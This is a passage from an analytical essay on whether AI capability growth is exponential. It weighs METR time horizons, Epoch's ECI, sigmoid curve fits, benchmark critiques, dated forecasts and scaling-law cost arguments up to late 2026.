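Even if both sides accept every measurement, they can disagree about whether the growth is exponential. The table below shows four OpenAI models on several scales. The first three horizons are from Lee, the last is from Faisal, and the ECI scores are from Epoch. The last column applies METR's formula to 1-hour tasks, assuming each model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon.

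| Model | Time horizon | Doublings since GPT-4 | ECI | Expected success on 1-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes | 0 | 125.8 | 9% |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes | 3.3 | 142.3 | 41% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours | 5.5 | 150 | 72% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | About 40 hours | 9.2 | 167 | 96% |

Enthusiasts, moderates and skeptics can each cite accurate figures for their view, because the size of a step between models depends on the measure. In task length, the step from GPT-5 to Astra is about 60 times as large as the step from GPT-4 to o1, at 37 hours against 36 minutes. In ECI points, the two steps are almost equal, at 17 and 16.5. On 1-hour tasks, the later step is smaller, at 24 percentage points against 32.

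If the horizon h grows exponentially, log h rises linearly over time. Under the formula, the chance of success on a task of fixed length is a logistic function of log h, so it follows an S-shaped curve. GPT-2, with its 2-second horizon, would succeed at about 0.2% of 1-hour tasks. The score on those tasks would stay near zero for years, rise quickly and then level off below 100%. Every fixed test would show this pattern even if the horizon never stopped doubling.

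The ECI is close to a logarithm of the time horizon. In the table, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to between 4 and 5 points. At that rate, Epoch's 15 points a year would mean a doubling roughly every 110 days, which is close to METR's estimate. This makes it less likely that the growth is an artifact of either group's method, but the two measures aren't fully independent, since both rely on tasks that a computer can mark.

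When METR added Mythos in May, its 16-hour time horizon caused alarm online. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the model was not far above the trend on the ECI. Once the time horizon is long, an ordinary step on the ECI adds many hours to it, so both reactions may have been to much the same gain.

One advantage of hours over points is that they have a meaning outside AI. A task that takes a person 40 hours costs about ten times as much in wages as one that takes 4. Growth in hours therefore matters for estimating how much paid work a model could take over, and "exponential" is a useful description for that purpose. But there is no obvious reason to treat the 40-hour task as ten times as hard when judging how intelligent a model is.

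Time horizons also depend on whose hours are used to measure the tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the people who maintained it. Using maintainers' hours would therefore shorten every horizon. The doubling time would not change if the ratio were the same for short and long tasks, but if the ratio grew with task length, horizons measured in maintainers' hours would be growing more slowly, and the trend line might even bend.

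Some trend lines that seem to differ only in scale actually measure different things. In November 2026 OpenAI published the perplexity of its models after pretraining, which reflects how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little on this measure. METR's horizon rose from 4 minutes to about 6 hours between the same two models. Changing units can't turn a flat line into a rising one, so the two measures must be tracking different things. Perplexity after pretraining leaves out post-training, where Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI made nearly all its progress in those years.

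The chart supports skeptics who said pretraining had stalled, but not those who said the models had stopped improving. It also shows a large improvement in pretraining from GPT-5.3 onwards. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

Both sides can still agree on some points without choosing a unit. Every scale in the table ranks the four models in the same order, so the claim that nothing has improved is false on all of them. A sharp change of pace also still appears after a smooth change of scale, though its apparent size may differ. Both METR's horizons and Epoch's index show such a change in 2024.

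Forecasters can also predict performance on particular tasks. A forecaster and a skeptic could choose a set of software projects that take people a month and bet on when a model will complete half of them. They could settle the bet without agreeing on what counts as exponential.

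## Disputes over the curve, and how forecasts turned out

A skeptic can accept every time horizon METR has measured and still deny that the growth is exponential, because other curves can fit the same points. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania drew one such curve in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* and concluded that growth might already be slowing. They called continued exponential growth plausible, and said they wanted to show how fragile forecasts of it were, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

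### A curve that levels off

In the first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR considered a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises almost exponentially at first and then levels off at a ceiling. METR thought it would start to slow only far in the future. Ge and colleagues tested this on the 15 models that METR had classed as the best of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The inflection point of their sigmoid, where growth begins to slow, fell on June 6, 2025, eight months before they published.

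Ge and colleagues fitted the curve to the horizon itself, whereas METR fits its straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. Minimizing the squared error of the horizon itself gives long horizons far more weight. Overestimating GPT-2's 2-second horizon by a factor of 100 adds only about 11 squared minutes to the total error, while missing GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes by a tenth adds about 188. The early models therefore hardly affect the curve, and a few models from 2024 and 2025 determine its shape.

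The choice also makes the forecast much bolder than it sounds. Let L be the ceiling, t₀ the date of the inflection point and k the steepness. Then

h(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))), so h(t₀) = L/2.

After t₀ the horizon is more than L/2 but always less than L, so it can never double again.

METR's scores from that time show roughly where the ceiling would be. tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* on LessWrong that o3 had a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes and Grok 4 a horizon of 1 hour 50 minutes. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and xAI released Grok 4 in July, so the halfway point must be close to those values and the ceiling between 3 and 4 hours. If Ge and colleagues had instead fitted a sigmoid to the logarithm of the horizon, starting from GPT-2's 2 seconds, and found the same inflection date, the curve would have allowed another 11 doublings, up to about 4,000 hours.

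The first curve failed almost immediately. METR had already published a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, on the same set of tasks, but the model was not among the 15. By May, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, had far exceeded the ceiling. METR measured both on a newer set of tasks, but that change raised Opus 4.5's score by only about a tenth. The forecast is still wrong after allowing for uncertainty, since even the low end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is above 5 hours.

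### Two curves multiplied together

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more interesting model, in which a horizon is the product of two technologies:

h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r).

Here b is the base model's ability and r is the quality of its reasoning, which counts only for models trained to reason. Each follows its own sigmoid over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. The idea is that base models improved rapidly until scaling them became too expensive, and that reasoning then kept the overall trend going. The fitted inflection points are November 21, 2024 for base models, soon after o1-preview came out, and June 6, 2026 for reasoning.

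This model allows more growth. Once both inflection points have passed, b and the bracket can each grow by less than a factor of two, so the horizon can grow by less than a factor of four. The forecast stays close to METR's original trend line until about July 3, 2026, and then levels off. That line, starting from GPT-5 and doubling every seven months, would reach about 6 hours in early June, which would put the ceiling below 25 hours. Mythos was already well above the line in May. The third-hand figure of 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra would exceed the ceiling too.

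Ge and colleagues compared the curves by their average squared error on the horizon. If the units are minutes, the simple sigmoid typically missed by about 5 minutes, the two-part model by 14 and METR's exponential by 18. They admit that the comparison is unfair, because only the simple sigmoid was designed to minimize this error, and that their two-part model has more adjustable parameters than METR's line. With 15 data points, a more flexible curve will usually fit past data better, whether or not it forecasts well.

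They also proved that if several technologies multiply together, each following a sigmoid, and the inflection points are evenly spaced, the product grows exponentially at first, keeps growing while some of the curves are still rising, and levels off after the last one. In this simplified version, growth slows each time another curve levels off, whereas METR's doubling time got shorter in 2024. The version they fitted can produce a sudden gain when reasoning arrives, but the continued fast growth through 2026 then needs an explanation.

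The part of their argument that survives is that exponential growth will stop if breakthroughs stop, and that METR is in effect betting on more breakthroughs. Continued growth can't refute this, since a skeptic can say that a new breakthrough must have occurred. Testing the idea would require defining a breakthrough in advance, then checking whether horizons level off without one.

### Why early data cannot decide

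The failure of one sigmoid doesn't show that the growth is exponential. Early in its rise, a sigmoid closely follows the exponential curve E(t) = L · e^(k(t − t₀)), and the ratio between them is

h(t) / E(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(t − t₀))) = 1 − h(t)/L.

The sigmoid falls below the exponential by a fraction equal to the share of its ceiling that it has reached. At a tenth of the ceiling, it is a tenth lower. At the inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, it is half as high, which is a delay of one doubling, or a few months at recent rates. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 12, much more than this factor-of-two gap, so a forecaster would need several good measurements from beyond the halfway point to see the bend.

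For much the same reason, METR does not fit a sigmoid. It warns that when only the left side of the curve is available, small changes in the data produce "wildly different asymptotes". This is a good reason to ignore any particular ceiling, including the one Ge and colleagues found. It also means METR's data could not rule out a ceiling at ten times today's horizon.

Marcus calls the opposite mistake, assuming that growth will continue at the same rate, the "trillion pound baby" fallacy. A baby may double its weight in four months, but nobody expects it to keep doing so until college. Like the bacteria in a dish, AI may run short of something it needs, such as energy or chips. Forecasters can accept that growth must end, since the dispute is about when. We know when babies' growth will slow because we have seen adults, but we have no comparable reference for LLMs.

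An exponential curve can't describe percentage scores indefinitely, because they have a known ceiling. In spring 2026 a Substack article, *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, criticized four charts in which Ethan Mollick had drawn exponential curves through benchmark scores. On GDPval, a test of professional tasks scored against the work of human experts, the curve doubled every 237 days. It was at 87% on March 5, above GPT-5.4's actual score of 83%, and would pass 100% around April 21.

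The other charts had similar faults. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the curve was too high for each of the eight latest models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, it was too high for the first and last models and too low for those in between, which suggests the true shape is different. The samples were also small, with only five models on GDPval and seven on a set of pencil puzzles. The article concluded that all four charts showed sigmoids and therefore slowing improvement.

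The criticism of Mollick's curves is correct, but it doesn't show that AI progress has slowed. Scores on a fixed test level off near 100% even if the time horizon keeps doubling, so the apparent slowdown may come from the test's ceiling. Lewis (2026) goes further in *General capability*, arguing that no scale of AI capability has units of constant size, which undermines claims that progress has hit a wall as much as claims that it is exponential.

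The Substack article also suggests that better scores may come more from higher spending than from better models. On the puzzle benchmark's leaderboard, GPT-5.4 came first at $8.08 per attempt, while GPT-5.1 on a medium setting scored much lower at $0.28. Comparing two models on different settings can't separate the two causes, but the same concern applies to time horizons, because a model that can use extra running time productively may finish longer tasks.

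### METR's tasks and testers

Other critics accept the shape of METR's curve but distrust the data behind it. Witkin argues that the tasks are too unlike real work. METR itself had listed 16 features that make a task messy, such as the need for a scarce resource, a penalty for a single mistake, or changes while the work is under way. When it split its longer tasks into a messier and a cleaner half, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. Ruthenis, who had looked at the benchmark expecting to find a flaw of this kind, had already raised the same objection in *A Bear Case*.

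METR accepts most of this. It says on its page that the tasks are "much cleaner" than most paid work, that models do worse on messy tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests do. Naam's comparison with companies' own research tasks also suggests a large gap. These are good reasons not to treat a 12-hour horizon as the ability to do 12 hours of an employee's work. But the 30% figure describes the models in METR's first study, so it doesn't show whether later models improved.

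Witkin's second complaint is about the people METR timed, most of whom it found through its employees' professional contacts. The 97 tasks in its main collection had 286 successful human attempts, about three per task, and some people did several tasks. METR also paid by the hour, which Witkin thinks encouraged slow work. If people worked slowly, METR's estimates of task lengths and models' horizons would be too high.

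The pay is less damaging than it sounds, because METR also paid bonuses for success and speed. The fastest person to complete a task earned a bonus equal to the hourly pay multiplied by the average number of hours people spent on it. In response to the broader complaint, METR says its testers were skilled professionals who had instructions to work quickly. It agrees that experts who already knew the project would probably be faster.

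ErnestScribbler estimated how much errors in the human times could matter. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, would raise horizons by 28% to 47%, the opposite of what Witkin suspects. The doubling time hardly changed in any of these checks, but a bias that grows with task length would change it. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, those tasks would look too short, and the true growth would be faster than METR's line. ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data needed to check this.

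Witkin also pointed out that about a third of the tasks in METR's main collection have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. This could inflate the horizons, but it would make the trend steeper only if newer models had memorized more of the solutions than older ones.

Fithian's statistical study *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026) found a fault in the scale that does affect growth. It used METR's 228 tasks and 26 models to examine how a task's difficulty for AI depends on the time it takes people. METR assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Fithian found that this roughly holds for very short and for long tasks, but that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. AI can therefore progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold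 increases.

This makes part of the acceleration in 2024 look less impressive, because the best horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o to 40 minutes for o1 in seven months, and most of that rise was in the easy range. The later gains look more impressive, since the rise from 40 minutes to 12 hours was entirely beyond that range. The pause between GPT-4 and GPT-4o also looks more striking, because horizons barely moved in a range where they should have risen easily.

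Marcus objects that the chart covers only software tasks and so can't measure general intelligence. A model that can write programs for 16 hours may still be unable to watch a new two-hour film and discuss it sensibly. METR says the same about its tasks, but replies that it found similar exponential trends in other fields, with very different horizons. It expects horizons across all paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The similar trends are evidence that AI is improving at more than programming, but they don't fully resolve Marcus's objection, because work that nobody can score automatically is the hardest to include in such a comparison.

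### Few long tasks

The interval for Opus 4.6, 5 to 66 hours, is wide because only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people more than 16 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate from about 14½ hours to 8 or 20. His colleague David Rein wrote that METR really means it when it calls the measurement "extremely noisy."

METR lowered its estimate of 14½ hours to about 12 in March 2026, when it corrected a mistake in regularization, a statistical adjustment that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. In June METR obtained three incompatible readings for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not regard the figures as robust. Citing a single recent horizon to the nearest hour, in either direction, therefore implies more precision than METR claims.

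METR has responded by adding longer tasks. In its January update, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take 8 hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the new collection "nearly saturated". METR's November update added much longer tasks. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, timing one person on a 160-hour task costs $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for weeks to do it.

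Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, raises a more basic problem in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). A one-hour repair is hard to divide, but a month-long project usually splits into parts that a team can do at the same time. Many long tasks may therefore be bundles of shorter ones. If so, a model that can reliably do two-week tasks might manage much longer projects by dividing them up, and its measured horizon would rise sharply without a matching gain in ability. She doubts this would work completely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might take two months.

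### Half the time, or four times out of five

Marcus's other main objection is that METR's headline figure requires success only half the time. Mythos still had much more room for improvement on METR's tasks at an 80% or 95% standard. A programmer who can quickly recognize a bad result may find a model that succeeds half the time very useful, but a company that sends the results straight to customers can't use it.

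The simplest model of reliability assumes that the AI has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. If this failure rate is λ, the chance of finishing a task of length t is e^(−λt). The horizon at a success rate p is then

h_p = ln(1/p) / λ, so h₈₀ / h₅₀ = ln(1/0.8) / ln 2 ≈ 0.32.

On its first set of tasks, METR measured an 80% horizon of 27 minutes and a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5. The 80% horizon is therefore about 9% of the 50% horizon, not 32%. The table extends both curves to higher success rates. METR measured only the first two values in the last column, and the other two are extrapolated from its formula.

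| Required success rate | Constant failure rate | METR's curve for Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 95% | 21 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 7 seconds |

Opus 4.5 thus failed short tasks more often than the simple model predicts, and METR's curve implies that it would succeed more often on long ones. At ten times its 50% horizon, the curve gives it about a 20% chance of success, while a constant failure rate would give it 0.1%. This is probably because success depends heavily on which task the model gets, as it did for GPT-5 on tasks near its horizon, so most failures are not bad luck. This fits Ruthenis's view that the models have very uneven abilities. It also means that a user who learns which tasks a model can do will see fewer failures than the average suggests, and that retrying the tasks it can't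 do will often be useless.

The 7-second figure should not be taken literally. METR says it can't measure a 99% horizon without many more tasks, and faulty tasks would matter much more at that level. If errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect model would score 98%, below the 99% standard. Marcus is right that nobody has data at that level, but that doesn't show that reliability has stayed flat.

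A low ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon doesn't by itself show how fast either is growing. If the ratio is always 9%, the two have the same doubling time and run as parallel lines on a logarithmic graph. The 80% horizon then reaches any given length 3.4 doublings after the 50% horizon does, or 14 to 17 months later if horizons double every four or five months.

METR says that the trends in 50% and 80% time horizons are very similar, but the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon has fallen in recent models. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, or 18% of its 50% horizon. Three and a half months later, Opus 4.5 doubled GPT-5's 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon was only 2 minutes longer. A skeptic who looked only at these two models could reasonably say that reliable performance had stalled.

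The 80% time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with 80% reliability, had not stalled for long. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6, before the March correction, was 63 minutes, up from 37 seconds for GPT-4 three years earlier. The 80% horizon therefore doubled about every 160 days, compared with every 133 days for the 50% horizon. This growth was slower but still exponential over the period in which skeptics say that progress stopped.

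### Forecasts and outcomes

Forecasts with dates are a useful check on both sides because no one could adjust them to fit later results. The table includes those about time horizons. AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research and soon surpassing people at everything. It assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would be faster than the last.

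| Forecast | What it implied | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, April 2025 | An 80% horizon of about 4 hours by the end of 2025 | 27 minutes for Opus 4.5 |
| Cotra, January 2026 | A 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with 15 to 40 as the likely range | About 40 hours, as reported in November |
| Ge and colleagues, February 2026 | A ceiling of 3 to 4 hours on the simple sigmoid | At least 16 hours in May |
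| Cotra, March 2026 | Over 100 hours by the end of 2026 | Not reached by November |
| Lee, April 2026 | Week-long tasks in 2027, if the older trend held | Reported for a model released in September 2026 |

Ruthenis's predictions of March 2025 mostly concern other measures. One was that GPT-5 would be an even smaller improvement than GPT-4.5. But METR's horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to about 3 hours for GPT-5, and if GPT-4.5 was only subtly better than GPT-4, nearly all of that gain came afterwards. He did foresee that OpenAI might use the name GPT-5 for a combination of its existing products, and he can answer that he meant larger pretraining runs, but that defends the prediction only by limiting it to pretraining.

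*A Bear Case* was too optimistic about AI on one point. It mostly expected models to beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025, calling the benchmark "not that difficult". Epoch later added the hardest tier, which models did not beat until September 2026. But *A Bear Case* did not expect models to solve mathematics as a whole, and the results of late 2026 make that view much harder to defend. It also expected that by the end of 2025 the evidence would leave little reason to believe any other view. But that December, METR published a time horizon of nearly 5 hours for Opus 4.5, about twice GPT-5's.

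His prediction that training on checkable answers would not carry over to other fields has held up better. METR's November results on judgment tasks are consistent with it, and Newsroom America quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor saying he is not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work. It is too early to judge Ruthenis's central forecast, that LLMs will be useful tools in the 2030s but will not become AGI.

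Forecasters who expected fast progress also made large mistakes. In August 2025, readers of tdo's notes pointed out that AI 2027 had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench by the end of that month, when the best model had about 75%. One reader doubted that any model would reach a time horizon eight times GPT-5's that year, and none did. The AI Futures Project later graded its own scenario and found that the measurable quantities had advanced in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace, which was still far from flat.

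Greenblatt erred in both directions. He had seen fairly good arguments that horizons might reach 8 hours by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon that month was a little over 2 hours, and he concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than its historical rate. For 2026, according to Mowshowitz, he expected AI to speed up AI development by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR investigated Anthropic and estimated that progress on easily measured tasks had sped up by a factor of about 2, with a range of 1.3 to 3. METR attributed about 80% of the increase to Anthropic's use of its own AI. The two estimates measure slightly different things, but the bottom of METR's range, 1.3, is the top of Greenblatt's.

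After Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February, halfway to her forecast for December, Cotra said she had underestimated AI. The model had also solved 14 of the 19 software tasks of more than 8 hours at least once, though only four reliably. She then guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. The 40 hours reported for Astra are at the edge of her original range and well below her revised guess. Even a model released on December 31 would reach only about 85 hours if the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months. So her original forecast may turn out to be closer than her revised one, which relied on one very noisy measurement.

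Wider groups of experts have tended to underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI researchers and people with good forecasting records, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. The same panel's median date for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, is 2050. Underestimating benchmark scores doesn't make that date wrong, since an expert may doubt that higher scores lead to AGI.

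After METR's report on Anthropic, forecasts moved sharply. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, said that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", by which he means AI systems rapidly building better AI systems. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him, along with a skeptic who objects that the report "is missing too much" after Anthropic's redactions. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz also expects much faster progress in 2027, but worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the standard expectation, when he considers it only a real possibility.

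## Theoretical arguments: rising training costs and missing abilities

Some skeptics base their arguments on how LLMs work rather than on test results. They say that each improvement costs many times as much as the last, so progress will slow when companies can't or won't pay for the next one. They also say that LLMs lack certain abilities entirely, and that getting better at everything else brings them no closer to general intelligence.

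### What ten times the computing power buys

The cost argument starts from the research that persuaded companies to spend so much. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained networks ranging from 768 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to 1.5 billion, and measured how well each one predicted text it had not seen. The prediction error, or loss, for a single token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if the model gave that token a probability of 50%, and 0 if it gave it 100%.

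Averaged over a large sample of text, the loss L followed a simple formula. If C is the computing power used in training and C₀ is a constant, then

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05.

The formula assumes that developers divide the computing power well between a larger model and more text. Ten times as much computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89, a fall of 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computing power. The table applies this to a company whose first training run cost $1 million, assuming the price of computing power stayed the same.

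| Computing power | Cost | Loss, as a share of the first model's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | 100% |
| 10 times | $10 million | 89% |
| 100 times | $100 million | 79% |
| 1,000 times | $1 billion | 71% |
| 1,000,000 times | $1 trillion | 50% |

Enthusiasts liked the formula linking a model's loss to its computing power because it held across eight orders of magnitude, so a company could expect a larger model to be better before paying for it. Skeptics point out that spending has to grow exponentially to lower the loss by a constant percentage each year, and that if spending stops growing and methods stay the same, the loss stops falling.

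Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the curve flattening, but said it must flatten before the loss reaches zero, because even a perfect predictor can't know exactly what a writer will say next. They found that a model 8 times larger needs about 5 times as much text, and that enlarging only the model brings diminishing returns. A shortage of text could therefore slow progress even for a company with unlimited money.

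Loss and ability have no fixed relationship, so an 11% fall in loss could still accompany a large gain in ability. Suppose one token in 1,000 depends on a hard step of reasoning, such as the result of a calculation. A model that gives the right result a 5% chance has a loss of about 3 on that token. If a better model almost always gets it right, its loss there drops to about 0, but its average loss over the whole text falls by only 0.003. A model could achieve the same fall without any new ability by becoming slightly surer of every ordinary word, such as by giving each one a probability of 50.15% instead of 50%.

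OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on the company's main test set and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these losses use natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and GPT-4's to choosing among 2.5. Pachocki says that models with losses below 0.8 have shown powerful new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity, and that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at those levels. Forecasters therefore can't work out next year's abilities from next year's loss, and a small fall in loss doesn't let skeptics conclude that the gain in ability will be small.

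The lowest possible loss is also unknown, a limitation the post acknowledges, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). If it were 0.6 on this test set, a model whose loss fell from 0.91 to 0.76, a drop of only 16%, would have removed about half of its avoidable error.

### The reports of a wall

In late 2024, news outlets began to report that larger pretraining runs were disappointing AI companies. According to News Anyway's *Are We Approaching Peak AI* (2026), Bloomberg reported that an OpenAI model called Orion had fallen short of OpenAI's expectations, and The Information reported similar difficulties at Google and Anthropic. The article also says that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought that scaling up pretraining had reached a standstill and that "the age of scaling" was giving way to an age of "wonder and discovery".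 It is a weak source because, by its own disclosure, Claude wrote it, and it mistakenly refers to Sutskever as "she".

But people in the industry were saying similar things in public. Newcomer's *Our Biggest Takeaways from Cerebral Valley* reports that at a November 2024 summit, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, said that pretraining had "genuinely hit a wall" but that progress in AI had not. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of the researchers behind the 2020 scaling laws, told the same audience that he had seen nothing to make him expect a slowdown.

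Both men had a commercial interest, since Wang's company sold data for post-training and Amodei's sold models. A month later, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl warned against deferring to insiders, noting that insiders have often said what suited their business. *Is AI progress slowing down?* (Willison, 2024) quotes their essay at length.

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, the model that Ruthenis found only subtly better than GPT-4. Expectations then moved to GPT-5. Newport thought it was slightly better than earlier models for some uses and worse for others, and he quoted Marcus calling it "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming". Within days, more than 4,000 people had signed a petition asking OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o. The petition is poor evidence about ability, because many users may have preferred the older model's manner,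 but it shows that GPT-5 was not an obvious leap to everyone who tried it.

The best evidence about pretraining came later, from OpenAI's post. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyzed the post's loss figures for 13 models, measured on internal code that OpenAI had kept out of training. From 2022 to early 2026, the loss fell by only about 0.022 a year. GPT-4's loss was 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5's, so the loss fell little in the three years after GPT-4.

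The stall ended in February 2026, after which the loss fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast as before. The 2020 formula gives a rough estimate of the computing power this would have required through scaling alone. Starting from a loss of 0.9, the older rate would require computing power to grow about 1.6-fold a year and the newer rate about 45-fold. No company could plausibly sustain 45-fold growth, so unless the formula is badly wrong for this test set, better methods must explain much of the gain. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI mainly credits long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly the automation of its research.

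Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the figures as public confirmation from a company that normally keeps such data secret. But the figures come from only one company and one kind of text. If OpenAI's newer models trained on a larger share of code, their loss on code would fall faster than their loss on prose.

In an early 2026 interview with The Indian Express, *Making models bigger won't get us far, AI must adapt like humans*, Sara Hooker, who used to lead research at the AI company Cohere, said that "scaling laws are broken now". She argued that developers could no longer get gains by enlarging transformers, the type of network behind today's LLMs. She spoke around the time of the AI Impact Summit, in about the same month that OpenAI's loss began to fall steeply. Hooker also runs Adaption Labs, which is developing an alternative, so she has a commercial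 interest too.

Hooker was also on the 12-member panel behind Stanford's AI100 study, which assesses the field every five years. Its 2026 report appeared on November 10, twelve days before OpenAI's post. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, the panel concluded that scaling was running short of new, high-quality data and that computing power for frontier models had become too expensive. It expected the next advances to come from better algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason. The panel had warned that the report would be out of date by the time anyone read it, and its conclusions about pretraining may have been.

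The AI100 report describes the limits of one method and does not say that AI has stopped improving. Its conclusions, as listed in Smith (2026), *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, include the statement that the pace of the past five years was "unprecedented". This is compatible with Stanford's other regular survey, the AI Index, which covers results from all methods. Its 2026 edition describes capability as "accelerating, not plateauing", according to OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report*. One poor example in the AI Index is the rise in SWE-bench Verified scores from 60% to nearly 100% in a year, since OpenAI's audit suggests that a model writing correct fixes would struggle to get much above 84%.

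### Paying for longer answers

When pretraining stalled, companies put more effort into post-training. Newport compares pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up. In his metaphor, GPT-3 was a sedan and GPT-4 a sports car, and when the next car was no faster, mechanics went to work on the ones they already had.

The most important change was inference scaling, which means using more computing power when the model answers. A model can write out a longer chain of reasoning, or make many attempts and keep the best one. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in 10% of attempts. Fifty attempts will produce at least one correct solution 99.5% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵⁰), but this only helps if something, such as a program, can recognize which answers are correct.

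Narayanan, Kapoor and Ströbl accept that inference scaling works but expect it to work unevenly. In the passages Willison quotes, they say it suits problems with clear correct answers, such as coding and mathematics, and doubt it can do much for writing or translation. A model that has never encountered the idioms of a rarely written language can't work them out by thinking longer. Marcus similarly noted in February 2025 that every company using the method was showing off the same kinds of benchmarks, for math and code. METR's results of November 2026 showed rapid growth on checkable tasks and poor performance on those requiring judgment, which fits what Narayanan, Kapoor and Ströbl expected.

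The cost argument also applies to inference scaling. A company pays for pretraining once, but it pays for long answers every time someone asks a question. In June 2026 Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, said that its first AI tools had used about 5,000 to 20,000 tokens on a task and that its latest ones might use 1 to 5 million. That is at least 50 times as many, so even if the price of a token had fallen tenfold, each task would cost at least five times as much. "We're outrunning the efficiency improvements," he said (Kantrowitz, 2026, *AI Budget Increases, Fable’s Potential, AI’s Cyber Frontier*). The newer tools also do harder jobs, so the old jobs haven't necessarily become more expensive.

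### Replies to the cost argument

The usual reply is that a limit on one method isn't a limit on AI as a whole. *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, a post from early 2025, is by a journalist who had predicted in June 2024 that the next generation of models would disappoint, but withdrew the prediction after o3. GPT-4 came out almost three years after GPT-3, but OpenAI announced o3 only about three and a half months after o1, with large gains on science and programming tests. The day after the announcement, several major newspapers and magazines ran headlines suggesting that AI was slowing down. One study the journalist cited, on AI's benefits to materials scientists, later lost the support of MIT, where its author had worked, but his case about the models didn't depend on it.

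Another reply is that the cost of any given ability has fallen quickly. Hooker's essay "On the Slow Death of Scaling" gives an example, which News Anyway repeats. Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, outscored Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with about 22 times as many parameters. Hooker uses this to argue that size no longer decides which model is better, but it also shows that models can improve a lot without getting bigger.

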